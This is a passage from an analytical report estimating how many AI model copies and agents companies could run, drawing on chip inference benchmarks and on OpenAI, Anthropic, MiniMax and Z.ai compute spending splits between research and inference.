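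Part of this drop comes from the compute used for reading, which the copy-count rule leaves out. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so a copy that reads eight tokens for each one it writes needs nine times the compute. The 13,900 copies in the example would fall to about 1,500. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, can avoid some of this by storing their work on earlier text and reusing it. Epoch's formulas count the compute for reading the whole input on every request, so its lowest figure is probably too low for agents. But SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the chips' memory, and that systems must move the stored data between machines and into slower kinds of memory.

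*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives Nvidia's GB300 about 25 times the capacity of the older H100 on agent workloads, although the GB300 does arithmetic only 2.5 times as fast. Communication accounts for some of the difference. Each chip of the GB300's generation has about 1.9 times as much capacity in a linked group of 72 as in a group of eight. Two clusters with the same FLOP/s could therefore differ tenfold in the number of agents they can run.

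In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6 times while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A forecast that started the year with the right number of agents and scaled it up with compute would be more than 40% too low by the end of the year. A count that assumes chips never wait for data still starts out too high. Newer chips reduce that overestimate by leaving less of their computing capacity unused, but once very little is unused, capacity for agents can grow only as fast as compute.

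Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by using direct measurements. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many agents a system can sustain at acceptable speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. At those rates, 10,000 GB300s could run 575,000 agents, while 10,000 H200s could run 14,000.

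## What AI companies spend on training and inference, 2019 to 2026

A count of 575,000 agents on 10,000 chips assumes that the chips do nothing else. AI companies also use chips to train their next models and test ideas, so a forecaster who knows how much compute a company has still needs to know what share of it goes to inference. Few companies publish that share, so the evidence comes mostly from leaks, press reports and IPO filings, and nearly all of it is in dollars.

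### Figures up to 2025

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022) reported that inference took about 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning in sampled weeks of 2019, 2020 and 2021. The figure is reliable because it comes from Google's own data, but it covers all of Google's machine learning, so it is a poor guide to a company that mainly develops language models.

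Epoch AI combined reports in The Information and The New York Times to estimate OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion of research compute whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion and total research compute, including training, $5 billion. Inference was then 26% of total compute spending, or 31% if the full cost of the additional research compute was only $1 billion. The figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

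Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute spending, or about $480 million, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. The estimate is very uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost of that model alone could therefore be anywhere from $130 million, using the low end of all three ranges, to $1.2 billion, using the high end.

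Karnofsky and Steinhardt estimate how many copies of a model can run by dividing the compute used to train it by the compute each copy needs. OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 was about 14 times what it spent on final training runs. Applying the method to those runs alone would therefore miss most of the chip time the company could have used to run copies that year.

The best-sourced figures are for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI found from their prospectuses that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year. Z.ai's research figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, so it omits work on hardware the company owns. Other companies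 can also download Z.ai's open models and run them at their own expense, and Z.ai's accounts don't include those copies.

Epoch's figures for Anthropic in 2025 are less certain. The Information reported that the company spent $4.1 billion training models and expected $4.5 billion of revenue with a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Epoch treated the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as inference compute, which makes inference 40% of combined spending on training and inference.

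The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, with close to half of the costs, or about $17 billion, paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Epoch AI separately estimated that the $50 billion OpenAI had committed to compute for 2026 was roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which also implies about $17 billion. The agreement between the two figures supports the total, but neither separates research from inference.

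### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its sale of shares, became public on October 26. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing added the third quarter, when the company spent $9.863 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined.

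These totals combine inference with research, including the cost of training new models (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). They don't establish a gross margin, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) adds that the filing omits the number of tokens processed, the cost per token, and how much of the contracted computing capacity is in use. None of these analyses divides the spending between serving customers and research, so they can't replace the press estimate of the 2025 split.

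Other published figures suggest that Anthropic spent more on compute in 2025 than the $6.8 billion in the press estimate. Sacra gives compute spending of $4.381 billion for the first nine months, and its revenue figures imply fourth-quarter revenue of $2.04 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned 67 to 69 cents per dollar of compute in that quarter, which implies about $3 billion of compute and a total of about $7.4 billion for the year. The inference share was about 45% if the additional $0.6 billion was all inference and about 36% if it was all research, a range that includes the press estimate of 40%.

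The filing also limits what the split could have been in 2026. In the second quarter Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. At the 2025 gross margin of 40%, serving customers would have cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, more than the company spent on all its compute. Assuming that compute makes up nearly all the cost of serving customers, the margin must have risen to at least 52%. But that still allows a wide range of inference shares:

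| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Gross margin | Inference share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 48 cents | 52% | 100% |
| 30 cents | 70% | 62% |
| 15 cents | 85% | 31% |

The last row uses the 85% margin from the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. This figure applies only if the margin is revenue minus the full cost of serving customers in the same quarter. If it covers only some products or leaves out free users, the inference share would be higher.

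### What the categories hide

Accounts classify compute by its purpose, while a copy count depends on what the chips are doing. The two often disagree.

Much of a company's research spending goes to salaries, so counting all of it as compute overstates research compute. MiniMax's expenses totaled $314 million, including $38 million for inference. Only about half of the remaining $276 million was research compute. Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs, so $2.9 billion of Anthropic's estimated 2025 expenses covers both.

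Free users cause the opposite problem, because a company can record the cost of serving them as marketing, on the grounds that some will later pay. Epoch derives its inference figure for Anthropic from the gross margin, which would leave this cost out. The chips still run copies for free users, so the true inference share would be higher than the estimate.

Reinforcement learning counts as training, but much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts at problems. Denain and Wu therefore assume that it uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, at 5 to 20% of their theoretical speed instead of 15 to 35%. This assumption is uncertain, since their appendix gives 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning. A lab that spends heavily on reinforcement learning may already be running many more copies than its inference share suggests, although the additional copies are used for training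 and don't serve customers.

The most important omission for forecasters is the AI agents that work for a lab's own researchers, because their compute counts as research. These agents are the copies meant in the argument that AI could speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, agents using 0.5% of a fixed stock of compute would use 32% six months later. Growth can't stay that fast for long, but an estimate of the split that is even a year old could miss most of the agents working in a lab.

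Spending is also an imperfect measure of how many chips a company uses. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute spending rose 77%, but Strauss and O'Reilly report that $5 billion of it went on short-term capacity priced well above the company's long-term contracts, so the number of chips probably rose by less than 77%. Anthropic is also leasing more equipment directly, and it accounts for those leases more like investments, spreading the costs over time. Its future expenses may therefore track its chip use less closely.

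Dollars have one advantage over FLOP for estimating how many copies a company could run, because they include the time that chips sit idle. Chips often sit idle during research because experiments fail or researchers need time between runs. A share calculated from the operations performed would leave out this time, even though a company could use it by switching the chips to inference.

### Do companies spend equally on each?

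Epoch AI predicted that companies would spend similar amounts on training and inference, provided that a tenfold increase in one can replace about a tenfold increase in the other. Spending by the four AI companies appears to contradict this, since all of them spent more on research than on inference. Anthropic spent 1.5 times as much, OpenAI 2.8 times, MiniMax 3.7 times and Z.ai 20 times.

But the argument was about training a model and then running it, and most research compute goes to other things. Using only final training runs changes the result:

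- OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs and $1.8 billion on inference, so inference was 3.8 times as large.
- MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs over a year. At its nine-month rate, a year of inference cost about $51 million, or 1.6 times as much.
- Z.ai spent about $27 million on final runs over a year and about $18 million on inference at its half-year rate, so training was 1.5 times as large.

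All three companies are within a factor of four of equal spending. This is reasonable agreement for such a simple argument, but weak confirmation of it, because the sample is small, the periods match only roughly, and the estimates of final runs have wide error bars. The comparison also depends on leaving experiments out. An experiment that leads to a more efficient model can reduce inference compute for years, so a company has good reason to weigh its cost against inference too. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated exchange rates for individual techniques such as overtraining, and these don't show how much a company should spend on looking for new techniques.

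Growth may explain some of the remaining research spending. A company trains a model before it has the customers who will use it, so its spending in a given year covers training for next year's demand but inference for this year's. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. If the inference a model is meant for comes six months after its training, and inference grows as fast as total spending, the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research in 2025 should be compared with $5.4 billion of inference. Inference would then exceed research. The same adjustment for OpenAI, whose spending is growing threefold a year, raises its inference from $1.8 billion to $3.1 billion, still well below its $5 billion of research spending.

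### Turning shares into copies

If a company uses a share s of its compute for inference, moving all of it to inference multiplies the number of copies by at most 1/s. Moving half of its research compute multiplies the number by (1 + 1/s)/2. Both formulas assume that the company runs the same model with the same amount of text per request, and that its research chips are as good for inference as its inference chips.

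| Company and period | Inference share | Copies after moving half of research | Copies after moving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, sampled weeks of 2019–2021 (energy) | 60% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 2.4 times | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 (press estimate) | 40% | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 21% | 2.9 times | 4.7 times |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% | 11 times | 21 times |

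Z.ai's multiplier is large because it was paying for so little inference. A company with 20 times Z.ai's compute and an inference share of 100% would have a multiplier of only 1, but could run far more copies.

These multipliers apply only to copies that a company is already running for customers. The copy-count rule already assumes that every chip runs copies. With Anthropic's 2025 split, the example cluster would run about 5,500 copies for customers, and stopping all research would raise that number to 13,900. Multiplying 13,900 by 2.5 would count the research chips twice.

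The limit is also less strict than it looks, because customers' use of a company's chips varies over the day. If the inference chips are half idle at night, the company could run more copies on them without taking chips from research. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its capacity is in use, and this omission affects estimates of copy counts as well as profits.

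A lab would rarely move all its training compute to running copies, because it would have to stop training its next model while competitors continued with theirs. If the new copies were AI researchers, they would also need compute to test their ideas. The value of another copy falls as the compute available for each one's experiments shrinks, so the best split probably keeps a large share for research even when the researchers are AIs.

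A lab that wanted to run more AI researchers could instead reassign the chips that serve its customers. With Anthropic's 2025 split, this would free 40% of the lab's compute without cutting its research budget. But customers pay for the chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, and Tully reports that it can't cancel 70%, by value, of its $630 billion in compute contracts. If Anthropic turned customers away for long, it would still owe that money but have much less revenue to pay it with.

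### Chips outside the company

A company can also run more copies by getting more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or under a tenth each on average. Finnveden's 2023 estimate of 500,000 copies assumed that people would run human-level AI on a quarter of the world's chips, at least 2.5 times the average share of those five developers. His count is therefore better read as an estimate for the whole industry, or for a world that has moved chips away from other uses, than for a single lab.

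Much of the remaining compute is already in use. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model developers, companies running open models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations as likely users. A lab would have to outbid them, and Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how quickly a lab can buy compute and at what cost. The company spent $5 billion on short-term compute, nearly as much as its entire compute bill for the previous quarter. That spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

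Over longer periods, buying more compute increases inference more than reallocating existing compute does. At fourfold growth a year, Anthropic's compute spending rises 2.5 times in about eight months, the same factor by which the company could have increased its inference compute in 2025 by ending all research. OpenAI's spending, growing threefold a year, takes about 15 months to rise 3.8 times, the most the company could have increased its inference compute in 2024 by the same means. Spending can also keep growing after that, while a company can move its research chips to inference only once.
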